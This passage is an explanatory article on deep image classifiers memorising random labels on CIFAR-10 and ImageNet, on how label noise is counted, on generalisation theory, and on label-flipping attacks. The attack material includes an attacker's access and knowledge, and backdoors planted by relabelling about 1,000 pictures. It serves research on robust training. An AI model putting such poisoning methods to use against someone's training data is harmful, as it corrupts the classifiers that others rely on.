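# Deep networks that memorise random labels, and what this means for label-flipping attacks

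## What are random labels, label noise and label-flipping attacks?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "deer". It learns to do this from a training set, a collection of pictures that each carry a label naming their class. Some of the labels are usually wrong, because a person misread the picture, software guessed badly, or someone mislabelled it on purpose. Researchers use the term "label noise" for wrong labels in a training set, whatever the cause. In some experiments they replace every label with a class chosen at random, which gives a training set with random labels. In a label-flipping attack, someone with access to the labels changes some of them to make the trained classifier misbehave.

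### Training a classifier on CIFAR-10

The standard small dataset for this work is CIFAR-10, which Alex Krizhevsky built with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton from a larger collection of tiny images. It holds colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 pictures, 5,000 from each class, and the test set has another 10,000. The classes do not overlap. For example, sedans and SUVs count as automobiles, only big trucks count as trucks, and pickups appear in neither class.

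A deep neural network turns the pixels of a picture into ten scores, one per class, through many layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in this arithmetic are called parameters. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the network's prediction is the class with the highest probability.

Training uses a measure of how badly the network is doing, called the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which gives each picture a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the labelled class (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026, *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*). A network that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3 on every picture. The loss falls to about 0.1 if the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.9, and rises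 to about 6.9 if it gives that class a probability of 0.001.

That formula doesn't include the true class. Training on a wrong label therefore pushes the network harder the more confident it is in the right answer. If the network is almost sure, correctly, that a picture shows a truck, but the label says "deer", the loss is very large and training pushes the network hard towards "deer" for this picture.

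Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The computer works out which way a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, then moves every parameter a little that way. In practice each step uses a small batch of pictures, which makes the procedure *stochastic* gradient descent. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set; with batches of 100 pictures, an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 500 steps. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained their CIFAR-10 networks this way, shrinking the step size by 5% after each epoch.

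Training accuracy is the share of training pictures on which the network's answer matches the label, and test accuracy is the same share on pictures not used in training. The two can differ widely. Zhang and colleagues trained a small version of a network design called Inception, with about 1.6 million parameters, and it reached 100% training accuracy and 89% test accuracy. A plainer network of similar size also reached 100% training accuracy but only about 53% test accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. When they replaced all the training labels with random ones, the small Inception network still reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was no better than guessing.

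### Four ways for a truck to get the wrong label

Researchers usually describe label noise that comes from a random process with a table of probabilities called a transition matrix. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a picture truly of class *i* gets label *j*. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) sorts the kinds of noise by what this probability depends on.

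Under uniform label noise, every picture has the same chance of getting a wrong label, and each wrong class is equally likely. If 36% of labels are wrong, then about 3,200 of the 5,000 trucks keep the label "truck" and about 200 land in each of the other nine classes. A truck is as likely to be mislabelled "frog" as "automobile", a pattern no honest labeller would produce. Uniform noise is attractive because experimenters can create it with a line of code and theorists can analyse it mathematically.

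In class-conditional noise, the chance of each wrong label depends on the true class. The standard recipe for CIFAR-10, described in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019), relabels some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and swaps some cats and dogs in both directions. These are mistakes that a person might make. If each affected picture has a 40% chance of being relabelled, about 2,000 of the 5,000 trucks become automobiles. Every truck has the same chance of being relabelled, whether its picture is sharp or blurred.

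In instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the picture. A truck photographed from the side with its trailer will almost always be labelled correctly, but one photographed head-on and cropped at the cab may well be labelled "automobile". To check whether human errors follow this pattern, Wei and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to label all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, with three workers per picture. A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced this to 9%. They also built a deliberately bad set by using a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one, and 40% of its labels were wrong.

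They then split the pictures of each true class into five groups of similar-looking pictures and recorded how the labels went wrong in each group. For comparison, they generated artificial noise with the same average transition matrix. If errors depended only on the class, the human and artificial noise should have matched in each group, up to chance. The two did not match, and the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was about 10⁻³⁶. This seems to hold outside CIFAR-10 too. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports the same result from a similar test on Clothing1M, a collection of a million clothing pictures.

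In a label-flipping attack, the attacker chooses which labels to change rather than changing them at random. For example, an attacker might relabel 1,000 particular truck images as "deer" because those images and that label serve the attack's purpose. A transition matrix computed afterwards would show that 20% of trucks became deer, but not which trucks, which is what matters to the attacker.

Research papers often fail to distinguish flips chosen by an attacker from uniform noise. Wei and colleagues describe uniform noise as the case in which human labellers "maliciously assign a random label". *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a survey of attacks on training data by Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), defines a label-flipping attack with a formula that draws the new label at random from all the classes except the true one, which is uniform noise. The survey adds that an attacker can select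 the labels strategically to do more damage. An attacker may flip labels at random, but results about random flips need not apply to strategic ones.

### Counting the wrong labels

"40% label noise" can mean several different things, and the differences are large enough to spoil comparisons between experiments.

Zhang and colleagues corrupt labels by replacing each one, with probability *p*, with a class drawn uniformly from all *K* classes. The draw includes the true class, so a replaced label is still right with probability 1/*K*. The chance that a label ends up wrong is therefore *p*(*K* − 1)/*K*. With *p* = 0.4, ten classes and 50,000 labels, the procedure redraws about 20,000 labels, about 2,000 of those get their true class again, and about 18,000, or 36% of the total, are wrong. With two classes, the same *p* would make only 20% wrong.

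*Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) follows this convention too. Kim, Yim and colleagues (2019) call it "symm-inc" in *NLNL* and note that on CIFAR-10, nominal noise rates of 10%, 30% and 50% make 9%, 27% and 45% of labels wrong. Others, including Wei and colleagues and *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, count only changes to a different class, so their stated rate is the share of wrong labels.

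| Stated rate, ten classes | Wrong labels if the draw can return the true class | Wrong labels if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 40% | 36% | 40% |
| 80% | 72% | 80% |
| 90% | 81% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

The discrepancy is minor at low rates but important at high ones. At 90% under the first convention, a truck keeps its label 19% of the time and gets each other label 9% of the time, so "truck" is still the most common label on trucks. Under the second, it gets all ten labels equally often, so the labels carry no information. Lemire Paquin and colleagues, who give the conversion between the two rates, therefore require the share of wrong labels to stay below (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 90% for ten classes.

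With class-conditional noise, the flip probability can be higher than the share of labels that are wrong. The standard CIFAR-10 recipe flips labels in only five of the ten classes, so a flip probability of 40% makes 20% of all labels wrong.

It also matters whether the experimenter replaces labels or adds examples. Replacement keeps the training set at 50,000 pictures, so each new wrong label removes a correct one. The experimenter can instead keep all 50,000 correctly labelled examples and add α randomly labelled ones for each, where α is the dilution ratio. Random labels then make up α/(1 + α) of the enlarged set, so matching *p* = 0.4 takes α = 2/3, or about 33,000 extra examples. Both sets have 36% wrong labels, but the set with replaced labels has 30,000 untouched examples and the enlarged set has 50,000. A network might cope with the enlarged set and struggle with the other because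 it has more good data, so results from adding examples are weak evidence about an attacker who overwrites correct labels.

Training accuracy measures agreement with the labels as given, even when some are wrong. In the 36% example, a network that predicted the true class of every training picture would score only 64%. To score 100%, a network must also reproduce the 18,000 wrong labels. Researchers call fitting every training label, wrong ones included, interpolation. Memorisation is fitting the label of an individual example when the rest of the data would not predict that label. Test accuracy measures agreement with correct labels unless the experimenter states otherwise.

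### The attacker's position

Much of the work on attacks through training data assumes that the attacker can alter the pictures. An attacker who can change only the labels has less power, and *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) argues that this led people to believe, wrongly, that models trained on clean pictures were safe from some attacks. Label-only access is common. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that builders of large training sets need so much data that they automate and outsource the work, and labelling is an obvious part to outsource.

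Crowd workers are the clearest example of people who could carry out a label-flipping attack. Wei and colleagues paid their workers a base rate of three cents for ten pictures, did not use the true labels to accept or reject anyone's work, and blocked only workers whose answers followed a fixed or regular pattern. A mostly honest worker who occasionally lied would probably not have been caught. But the system assigned tasks at random, so a single liar could not have chosen his pictures, and under majority voting the other two workers would have outvoted him whenever they agreed. To get his false labels accepted reliably, he would need accomplices or a buyer who pays for only one label per picture.

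An outside labelling firm sees the whole set and returns the finished labels, so a dishonest firm, or one dishonest employee with enough access, could choose freely which pictures to relabel. Jha and colleagues point out that labels can also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a new "student" network on clean pictures, using the outputs of an existing "teacher" network as the labels, so whoever supplied the teacher controls every label. Because these labels are lists of probabilities, the attacker can change them slightly instead of switching outright from "truck" to "deer".

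The flip budget is the number or share of labels that the attacker can change. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 2% is 1,000 labels. Attackers with the same budget can differ in what they know, and Zhao and colleagues use the usual three grades of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the network's design, its parameters and the training data. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs to the finished system and see its answers. A grey-box attacker knows part of the picture. The labelling firm has an unusual mix of knowledge, since it holds all the training pictures but may not know what network its client will train on them. Jha and colleagues first give their attacker the design and the data, then test how well the attack works without them.

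Attackers also have different aims. The crudest is to lower accuracy on all classes, and the drop in overall test accuracy measures success directly. Another is to make the classifier fail on one class or group, for instance to classify trucks as automobiles while the other nine classes work normally. Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this. Misclassifying every truck in the test set would lower it by only ten points, and if the target were one uncommon kind of truck, the drop could be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs.

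The last aim is a backdoor, a hidden response to a pattern (the trigger) that the attacker can add to a picture later. The classifier might handle ordinary trucks correctly but return "deer" for any truck with small patches in its four corners. Jha and colleagues measure such an attack by the accuracy on clean test pictures, which should stay high so that nobody notices, and the share of triggered pictures that receive the attacker's chosen class. The attacker needs access to both the training labels and the pictures that the trained classifier receives. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding the trigger to some training pictures and relabelling them, which someone who controls only the labels cannot do. But Jha and colleagues planted one by relabelling 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, none of which contained the trigger.

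## Can a deep network fit labels that carry no information?

A deep network can easily fit labels that carry no information. The small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2016 fitted random labels as completely as true ones. This matters for label-flipping attacks because a network that could not fit labels that contradict the pictures would fail to learn many of the flipped labels. The result also undermined the standard mathematical explanation of why classifiers work on new pictures, and ten years later researchers still disagree about what should replace it.

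### Destroying the pattern by degrees

Zhang and colleagues borrowed their design from randomisation tests in statistics, which run a method on data where chance has wiped out the relationship under study. They trained on six versions of CIFAR-10:

- true labels, the dataset as Krizhevsky published it;
- partly corrupted labels, with the replacement probability *p* anywhere between 0 and 1;
- random labels, which is the case *p* = 1;
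- shuffled pixels, where one fixed rearrangement applies to every training and test picture, so that all the information survives but neighbouring pixels end up far apart;
- random pixels, where each picture gets a rearrangement of its own;
- Gaussian noise, where random numbers with the same mean and variance as the real pixels replace the pictures altogether.

The experiments used two convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters: a small Inception and a small AlexNet. They also used simpler networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), with one or three hidden layers of 512 units. The step size started at 0.1 for Inception and 0.01 for the others, and the randomised runs kept these settings. Each picture kept the same random label in every epoch, so the networks had a fixed set of labels to fit.

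The table gives the runs without any of the usual devices against overfitting. On true labels, all five networks reached 100% training accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
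| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks also fitted the scrambled pictures and the pure noise. When only some of the labels were corrupted, they fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, but test error rose steadily with that level towards the 90% expected from random guessing. So at moderate levels of corruption, a network learns the signal that remains and memorises the rest.

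Random labels also did not slow training much. The loss took longer to start falling, because the labels at first pull the parameters in unrelated directions, but then it fell quickly. The time to fit the training set grew with the share of corrupted labels, to at most about four times the time for true labels. The loss started falling sooner on random pixels and Gaussian noise than on real pictures with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because noise images lie further apart than two photographs of trucks do, which makes it easier to give them different labels.

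Attri and Guth (2026) repeated the experiment this month in *Memorization in image classification* and measured more precisely how much extra training random labels need. They trained convolutional networks on fractions of CIFAR-10, from one sixteenth upwards, and counted how many times each picture had to be shown before training accuracy reached 95%. The formula *a* + *b*/*n* fitted the counts well, where *n* is the number of training pictures. The constant *a* was 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, while *b* was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases. For the full 50,000 pictures, the formula gives about 12 presentations per picture for true labels and 36 for random labels, or three times as many.

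According to the formula, a randomly labelled picture takes fewer presentations when more unrelated pictures accompany it. With only 3,125 pictures, each random label needs about 59 presentations. Multiplying through by *n* helps explain this, because the total is *a* presentations per picture plus roughly 75,000 start-up presentations, a number that hardly depends on the task. Attri and Guth do not know what causes these start-up presentations. They mostly saw the same decline when they enlarged the batches along with the dataset, although on random pixels the advantage disappeared for the larger fractions.

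Zhang and colleagues also trained the full-size Inception V3 on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training pictures in 1,000 classes. On random labels it reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy, where guessing gives 0.1%. They had not retuned anything for the random labels, and thought some tuning would probably have brought training accuracy to 100%.

### Weight decay, dropout and augmentation

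Regularisers are standard methods for discouraging a network from overfitting. Weight decay penalises large parameters. Dropout switches off random units during training. Data augmentation crops, flips, rotates or recolours the training images so that the network rarely gets the same input twice. A natural guess was that these methods account for good test accuracy and that a network that used them could not fit random labels.

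The regularisers improved test accuracy on true labels, but the networks did well without them. On CIFAR-10, weight decay raised the small Inception's accuracy from 85.75% to 86.03%, and random cropping alone raised it to 89.31%. The effect was larger on ImageNet, where Inception V3 scored 77.84% on the test set with all three regularisers and 59.80% with none. Augmentation alone recovered most of that difference, reaching 72.95%.

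Regularisation mostly failed to prevent networks from memorising random labels. With weight decay at each network's default strength, the small Inception and the three-layer MLP still reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the one-layer MLP reached 99.21%. Inception V3 with both dropout and weight decay fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. The small Inception still reached 99.93% with random cropping and 99.28% with fuller augmentation, but Zhang and colleagues did not keep the training settings unchanged for these two runs. They raised a decay factor from 0.95 to 0.999 and trained for longer. The accuracy in these runs is also a running average over freshly altered pictures, so it is not quite comparable with the other figures.

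AlexNet was the exception, failing to converge on random labels when trained with weight decay. Without weight decay it had fitted 99.82% of them, and on true labels the same weight decay had slightly improved its performance. So a regulariser can sometimes block memorisation while leaving ordinary learning intact. But this was a single run with one coefficient, which is weak evidence that the effect is reliable, and a different step size might have let the network converge. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for good performance on new data, and the other runs support this.

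### A small network that fits any labels

The experiments tested only particular networks on particular random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network can fit *every* labelling of a finite dataset. The network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For *n* distinct points with *d* coordinates each, it has 2*n* + *d* parameters.

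The network computes

*c*(*z*) = *w*₁ max(*a*·*z* − *b*₁, 0) + … + *wₙ* max(*a*·*z* − *bₙ*, 0).

Here *a* is a list of *d* numbers. The formula multiplies each coordinate of the input *z* by the matching number in *a* and adds the results to get a single number, the projection of *z*. There are also *n* thresholds *b* and *n* output weights *w*, which makes 2*n* + *d* parameters in total. The proof finds values for them in three steps.

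First, we choose *a* so that all *n* points have different projections. Almost any choice works, because two points share a projection only if *a* lies in the plane perpendicular to the line between them, and a finite number of these planes cannot fill the whole space. We then number the points so that their projections increase, *x*₁ < *x*₂ < … < *xₙ*.

Next, we interleave the thresholds with the projections so that *b*₁ < *x*₁ < *b*₂ < *x*₂ < … < *bₙ* < *xₙ*. The first point then exceeds only the first threshold, so it switches on one unit. The second switches on two, and so on.

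Finally, we solve for the output weights. The first point involves only *w*₁, so its label fixes *w*₁. The second point adds only *w*₂ as an unknown, so its label fixes *w*₂. Each later point adds one more unknown, multiplied by *xᵢ* − *bᵢ*, which is positive. The system is therefore lower triangular with no zeros on the diagonal, and it has exactly one solution whatever the labels.

Take three points with projections 1, 2 and 3, thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and labels 1, 0 and 1. The equations are

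0.5*w*₁ = 1
1.5*w*₁ + 0.5*w*₂ = 0
2.5*w*₁ + 1.5*w*₂ + 0.5*w*₃ = 1

The first equation gives *w*₁ = 2. The second becomes 3 + 0.5*w*₂ = 0, so *w*₂ = −6. The third becomes 5 − 9 + 0.5*w*₃ = 1, so *w*₃ = 10. If someone flips the middle label to 1, the thresholds can stay the same and the weights become 2, −4 and 4. Labels drawn by chance and labels picked by an attacker are equally easy to fit, because the equations are solved the same way in both cases.

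For the CIFAR-10 images in these experiments, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, *d* is 2,352. A version with ten outputs, one score per class, can share the projection and thresholds across outputs. It would need 11*n* + *d* parameters, or 552,352, which is less than half as many as the smallest network in the table has.

The theorem shows that parameters fitting the labels exist, but gradient descent may not find them. The constructed network also classifies new points badly. In the three-point example, it outputs 2 for a new point with projection 1.5, −2 for one at 2.5 and 7 for one at 4, though every training label was 0 or 1. Fitting the training set barely constrains the network's outputs between the training points.

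### Why the classical bounds become empty

Statistical learning theory has an explanation for why accuracy on training data carries over to new data. It considers every function that the learning method could return. If that collection is limited enough, then with high probability every function in it has nearly the same error on the training set as on new data, including the one that training picks. Generalisation bounds are theorems that limit the difference between these two errors, and they need a measure of how rich the collection is.

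Rademacher complexity is one such measure, and its definition is close to the random-label experiment. Toss a fair coin for each of the *n* training pictures and write the result as σᵢ = +1 or −1. Look for the function *h* in the collection *H*, with outputs +1 or −1, that agrees best with the coins. Then average over all possible tosses:

R(*H*) = E_σ [ max over *h* in *H* of (1/*n*) Σᵢ σᵢ *h*(*xᵢ*) ].

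A function that agrees with a share *s* of the coins scores 2*s* − 1. If the best match is typically 55%, the complexity is 0.1. If the collection can reproduce any sequence of tosses, the complexity is 1, its maximum. Collections of simple functions have much lower complexity. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues, 2018) shows that for linear classifiers whose weights have length at most α, on inputs of length at most β, the complexity is at most αβ/√*n*. With α = β = 1 and 50,000 examples, this bound is about 0.0045.

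The corresponding guarantee appears in Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between training error and error on new data is at most

2R + √(log(2/δ) / 2*n*)

for every function in the collection at once. The square root is tiny here: with 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05 it is about 0.006. Everything depends on R, which Zhao defines on a classifier's errors instead of its outputs, so that its value is about half as large. Suppose the collection can fit any labelling. Then for any coin tosses it contains a function that errs on exactly the pictures that came up heads, and another that errs on exactly the tails. One of these groups holds at least half the pictures, so R is at least 1/2 and the bound is at least 1. The theorem then guarantees that the gap is no more than 100 percentage points, which was never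 in doubt.

Zhang and colleagues fitted one random labelling per network, whereas the definition of Rademacher complexity averages over all of them. With 50,000 pictures, one draw still comes very close to the average, because changing a single coin flip changes the best score by at most 2/*n*. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) treats training on random labels as an empirical approximation of Rademacher complexity. Any error makes the estimate too low, since gradient descent might miss the best-matching function.

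An older measure, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, is the size of the largest set of points that the collection can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is three. For networks of simple on–off units with *p* parameters, the known upper limit grows roughly as *p* log *p*, so bounds based on it are uninformative unless the examples outnumber the parameters. Theorists therefore already knew that this bound was uninformative for a network with over a million parameters trained on 50,000 pictures. The random-label runs fitted every label using gradient descent on real photographs, so theorists could no longer hope that such training reached only a small, well-behaved part of what the network could express.

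Other theorists start from the training procedure. A procedure is uniformly stable if replacing any one training example barely changes the loss on any other input, and this stability guarantees a small gap between training and test performance. The definition must hold whatever the labels are, so a uniformly stable procedure would show a small gap on random labels too. Gradient descent run to a perfect fit on random labels shows a gap of 90 points, so it is not uniformly stable.

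*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021 reprint) turned this into a general test. If a measure proposed to explain good performance has the same value on the true data and the randomised data, it cannot be the explanation. The small Inception network's gap between training and test accuracy was 14.25 percentage points on true labels and 90.22 on random ones. A bound on this gap that depends only on the architecture, the number of parameters, the pictures and the optimiser is the same in both cases, so it can never go below 90 points.

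### Objections to the original reading

The experiment does not refute any theorem. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that a limited collection of functions is necessary for a *guarantee* that holds for any data. A rich collection can still work well on real data, as the small Inception's 85.75% accuracy on true labels shows. The random-label runs also do not prove that a network trained on true labels is memorising. When right and wrong labels are mixed, a network usually fits the shared pattern first.

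Some bounds can also, in principle, differ between true and random labels, because they depend on the network that training produced. Margin bounds use how far the score for the labelled class exceeds the highest score for any other class, relative to the size of the weights. PAC-Bayes bounds start from a probability distribution over networks, fixed before anyone looks at the data, and get looser the further training moves from it. Both should be looser for a network that fits 50,000 random labels than for one that fits 50,000 true ones. Zhao credits the PAC-Bayes approach with non-trivial guarantees for networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, though, margin bounds typically guarantee nothing for networks that fit their training data perfectly, and the tight PAC-Bayes results depend on assuming that real data have a lot of structure.

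Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) attribute the memorisation of random labels to end-to-end training, where the labels shape every parameter. Their alternative has two stages. A large network first learns to represent pictures without labels, for example by learning to recognise that two altered copies come from the same photograph. Its parameters then stay frozen while a simple classifier learns to map the representations to labels. When they corrupted CIFAR-10 labels, end-to-end networks could always reach 100% training accuracy while test accuracy fell. In the two-stage systems, training and test accuracy fell together.

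They make this precise by adding noise to a small share of the training labels, say 5%, and splitting the gap between training and test accuracy into three parts. All accuracies here measure agreement with the original labels.

- The robustness gap is the training accuracy lost when the noise goes in.
- The memorisation gap is how much worse the classifier does on the corrupted pictures than on the training set as a whole.
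- The rationality gap is how much better it does on corrupted pictures than on new ones, and counts as zero if it does worse.

The intermediate terms cancel when the three are added, so the sum is at least the total gap. For a network that memorises everything, including 5% of labels that are all wrong, the parts are about 5, 95 and 0 points, which gives another useless bound of 100. For the two-stage systems, Bansal and colleagues prove that the total is small whenever the simple classifier's complexity is less than the number of examples, however large the frozen network is. This answers the question for systems built this way, because the large network is not trained on the labels and so cannot memorise them. It does not solve the original puzzle for end-to-end training, which was still slightly more accurate at the time.

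### What could explain the difference

If the collection of available functions is the same for true and random labels, the explanation has to involve which function training produces. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the inner weight matrices have low rank (few independent directions) after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones. Attri and Guth trained 20 networks from different random starting points on each kind of data. With true labels, the 20 gave similar predictions on test pictures. With random labels, they agreed on the training pictures, which they had all memorised, but on test pictures they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. The class each test picture received depended on the starting point, and over many starting points the ten classes came up equally often.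 This counts against the idea that a memorising network copies the label of the nearest training picture by some fixed measure of distance, since networks that did so would agree.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the mechanism in linear models, where gradient descent is easy to analyse. Suppose there is one training example, the point (1, 1) with target 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly, including (2, 0) and (100, −98). Gradient descent from zero can only move in the direction of the data point, so it stops at (1, 1), the shortest solution. With many examples, gradient descent from zero also reaches the shortest weights that fit the data, although the loss does not penalise length. Classifiers of this type work surprisingly well. One that fitted MNIST exactly had a test error of 1.2%, and one built on 32,000 random, untrained image filters had an error of 17% on CIFAR-10. But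 shorter solutions were not always more accurate. Better preprocessing halved the MNIST error while the length of the solution rose from about 220 to 390.

Many later accounts extend this idea by proposing that, among all the functions that fit the data, training tends to find a simple one, and that simple functions generalise. "Simple" may mean that the function has small weights, is smooth, or can be output by a short program. The effect also occurs outside deep networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work that reproduced the random-label result with Gaussian processes, a much older statistical method that can fit almost anything but favours smooth functions.

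Sterkenburg and colleagues also think these accounts have a gap. The classical theorems link good generalisation to a limited *collection* of functions. The newer accounts appeal to the simplicity of the *individual* function that training picks, and the researchers know of no comparable theorem for that. The simplicity of one function also depends on the language used to describe it. The family sin(α*x*) has only one parameter, yet its VC dimension is infinite. So calling a preference for small weights "Occam's razor" makes it sound justified without showing why small weights should suit image data. One possible repair they discuss is that people build datasets in ways that leave simple patterns in them. CIFAR-10 fits that description because its ten classes don't overlap and it leaves out pickup trucks.

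In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) study generalisation without relying on a clever optimiser. Their procedure draws the parameters of a large network at random, repeatedly, until a draw fits every training label. The procedure is infeasible to run and has no built-in preference for simple functions, but they prove that the resulting network still tends to generalise if a much smaller network could have produced the labels.

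The argument compares the volume of parameter settings that reproduce a small, accurate network with the volume of bad settings that fit the training data by luck. Suppose the large network has *W* units in each of *D* layers and the small one has *w* units per layer. The large network can reproduce the small one with *w* of its units per layer, as long as the connections into them from the other units stay close to zero. The remaining parameters can take almost any value, so only about *wWD* of roughly *W*²*D* parameters need to be right. The share of all settings that work is therefore about *q* to the power −*wWD*, where *q* reflects how precisely each of those parameters has to be set. A setting that errs on a share *t* of new inputs fits *n* training examples by luck with probability (1 − *t*)ⁿ, which is about e^(−*tn*). Once *tn* is larger than *wWD* log *q*, the good settings take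 up far more volume than the lucky bad ones, and a random draw that fits the data will almost certainly have an error below *t*. This guarantee requires that some small network fits the data. No small network fits 50,000 random labels, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them, which is correct because random labels can't be predicted on new inputs.

This is arguably the cleanest answer so far to why the same network can memorise noise and still generalise on true labels, but the bound is loose. With *w* = 10, *W* = 512, *D* = 3 and 50,000 examples, *wWD*/*n* is already 0.31, and the general formula for log *q* gives more than 18, so the bound on the error exceeds 1. The argument also assumes that a small network explains the data, which is the kind of assumption Sterkenburg and colleagues want justified.

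Madhow and Wang extend the theorem to training sets in which an adversary has inspected the inputs and then altered up to *m* labels. Their result covers numerical labels and bounded changes. The proof adds a narrow spike to the small network for each altered label, so a fairly small network still fits all the labels. When a share ε of the labels is altered and the network's depth grows suitably with the data, the error bound is about *W*ε for a network of width *W*, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a network 512 units wide, the bound is below 1 only when fewer than about 100 of 50,000 labels have been altered.

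## Does a network learn the true pattern before it memorises wrong labels?

A network trained on a mix of right and wrong labels usually learns the pattern that many pictures share before it fits the individual wrong labels. During this first phase, which researchers call early learning, the network gives the correct class for most mislabelled pictures, even though training pushes it towards the wrong one. Several methods for coping with bad labels rely on this. But the order depends on how the errors arose and how the network is trained, and researchers have found a case where the network learns the wrong labels first.

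### Easy examples and hard examples

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) built on the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues by asking whether networks fit real data the way they fit noise. All examples should be about equally hard to learn if a network stores each one separately, but if it relies on shared patterns, the examples that match those patterns should be easier.

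Arpit and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron for a single epoch, 100 times over, with new random starting weights and a new order of the data each time, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data the counts varied widely, because the network got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When Gaussian noise replaced the pictures, the counts varied no more than they would if every example had the same chance of being misclassified. Real pictures with random labels showed slightly more variation than chance would give, which Arpit and colleagues read as a sign that the network still used some shared patterns. Such patterns can exist because similar pictures sometimes get the same random label by chance.

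They also measured how strongly each example influenced the loss later in training. On real data a few examples had a large influence, and on random data nearly all of them did. This test used a tiny network and 1,000 shrunken MNIST digits, so it is weaker evidence than the first.

In their experiments, fitting noise took many more epochs as the dataset grew, whereas Attri and Guth later found that it took fewer. The experiments used different networks and different thresholds for calling the data fitted, which may explain the difference.

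### Validation accuracy peaks before the network fits the noise

Arpit and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and tracked validation accuracy, measured on correctly labelled pictures held out from training. Validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high, then declined as the network fitted the remaining labels.

Arpit and colleagues also used the critical sample ratio to test whether the network's function becomes more complicated at that point. A picture is a critical sample if changing each of its pixel values by at most *r* can change the class that the network gives it. The ratio is the share of pictures in a set that are critical samples. They used *r* = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too small a change to see. If many pictures lie this close to a boundary between classes, the network must have divided the space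 of pictures into many small regions. For example, to fit the label "deer" on one truck surrounded by other trucks, it has to create a small deer region, and nearby trucks then lie close to its edge.

"A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks" estimates the critical sample ratio, the share of pictures that a small alteration can push into a different class. Checking every possible alteration is infeasible, so the paper uses a search. Starting from a picture, the search repeatedly steps in a direction that changes the network's output, adds a random nudge and stays within the allowed distance. The search can miss alterations that exist, so the measured ratio can be too low. On validation pictures, the ratio was higher for networks trained on noise than for those trained on real data. When only some labels were random, it rose sharply as the network went from fitting the real pattern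 to fitting the noise.

Arpit and colleagues also compared regularisers by training a separate network for each method and strength, on random labels and on real ones. Dropout was the best at reducing the fit to random labels without lowering validation accuracy on real data, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds slightly altered pictures that fool the network. Zhang and colleagues had found that dropout barely hindered memorisation, but they kept standard settings, whereas Arpit and colleagues tried dropout rates up to 0.9. The results are compatible because how much dropout slows memorisation depends on the rate.

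### Following the mislabelled pictures through training

In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) compared a network's answers on its training pictures with the true labels. This gives more direct evidence about the mislabelled pictures than validation accuracy does. They trained a four-layer network with 4.8 million parameters on 50,000 MNIST digits, after giving some of the digits random labels. After 200 epochs the network had fitted nearly all the corrupted labels and did badly on new digits. When they stopped after a few epochs instead, its answers on the training digits matched the true labels almost 100% of the time, even with half the labels redrawn at random.

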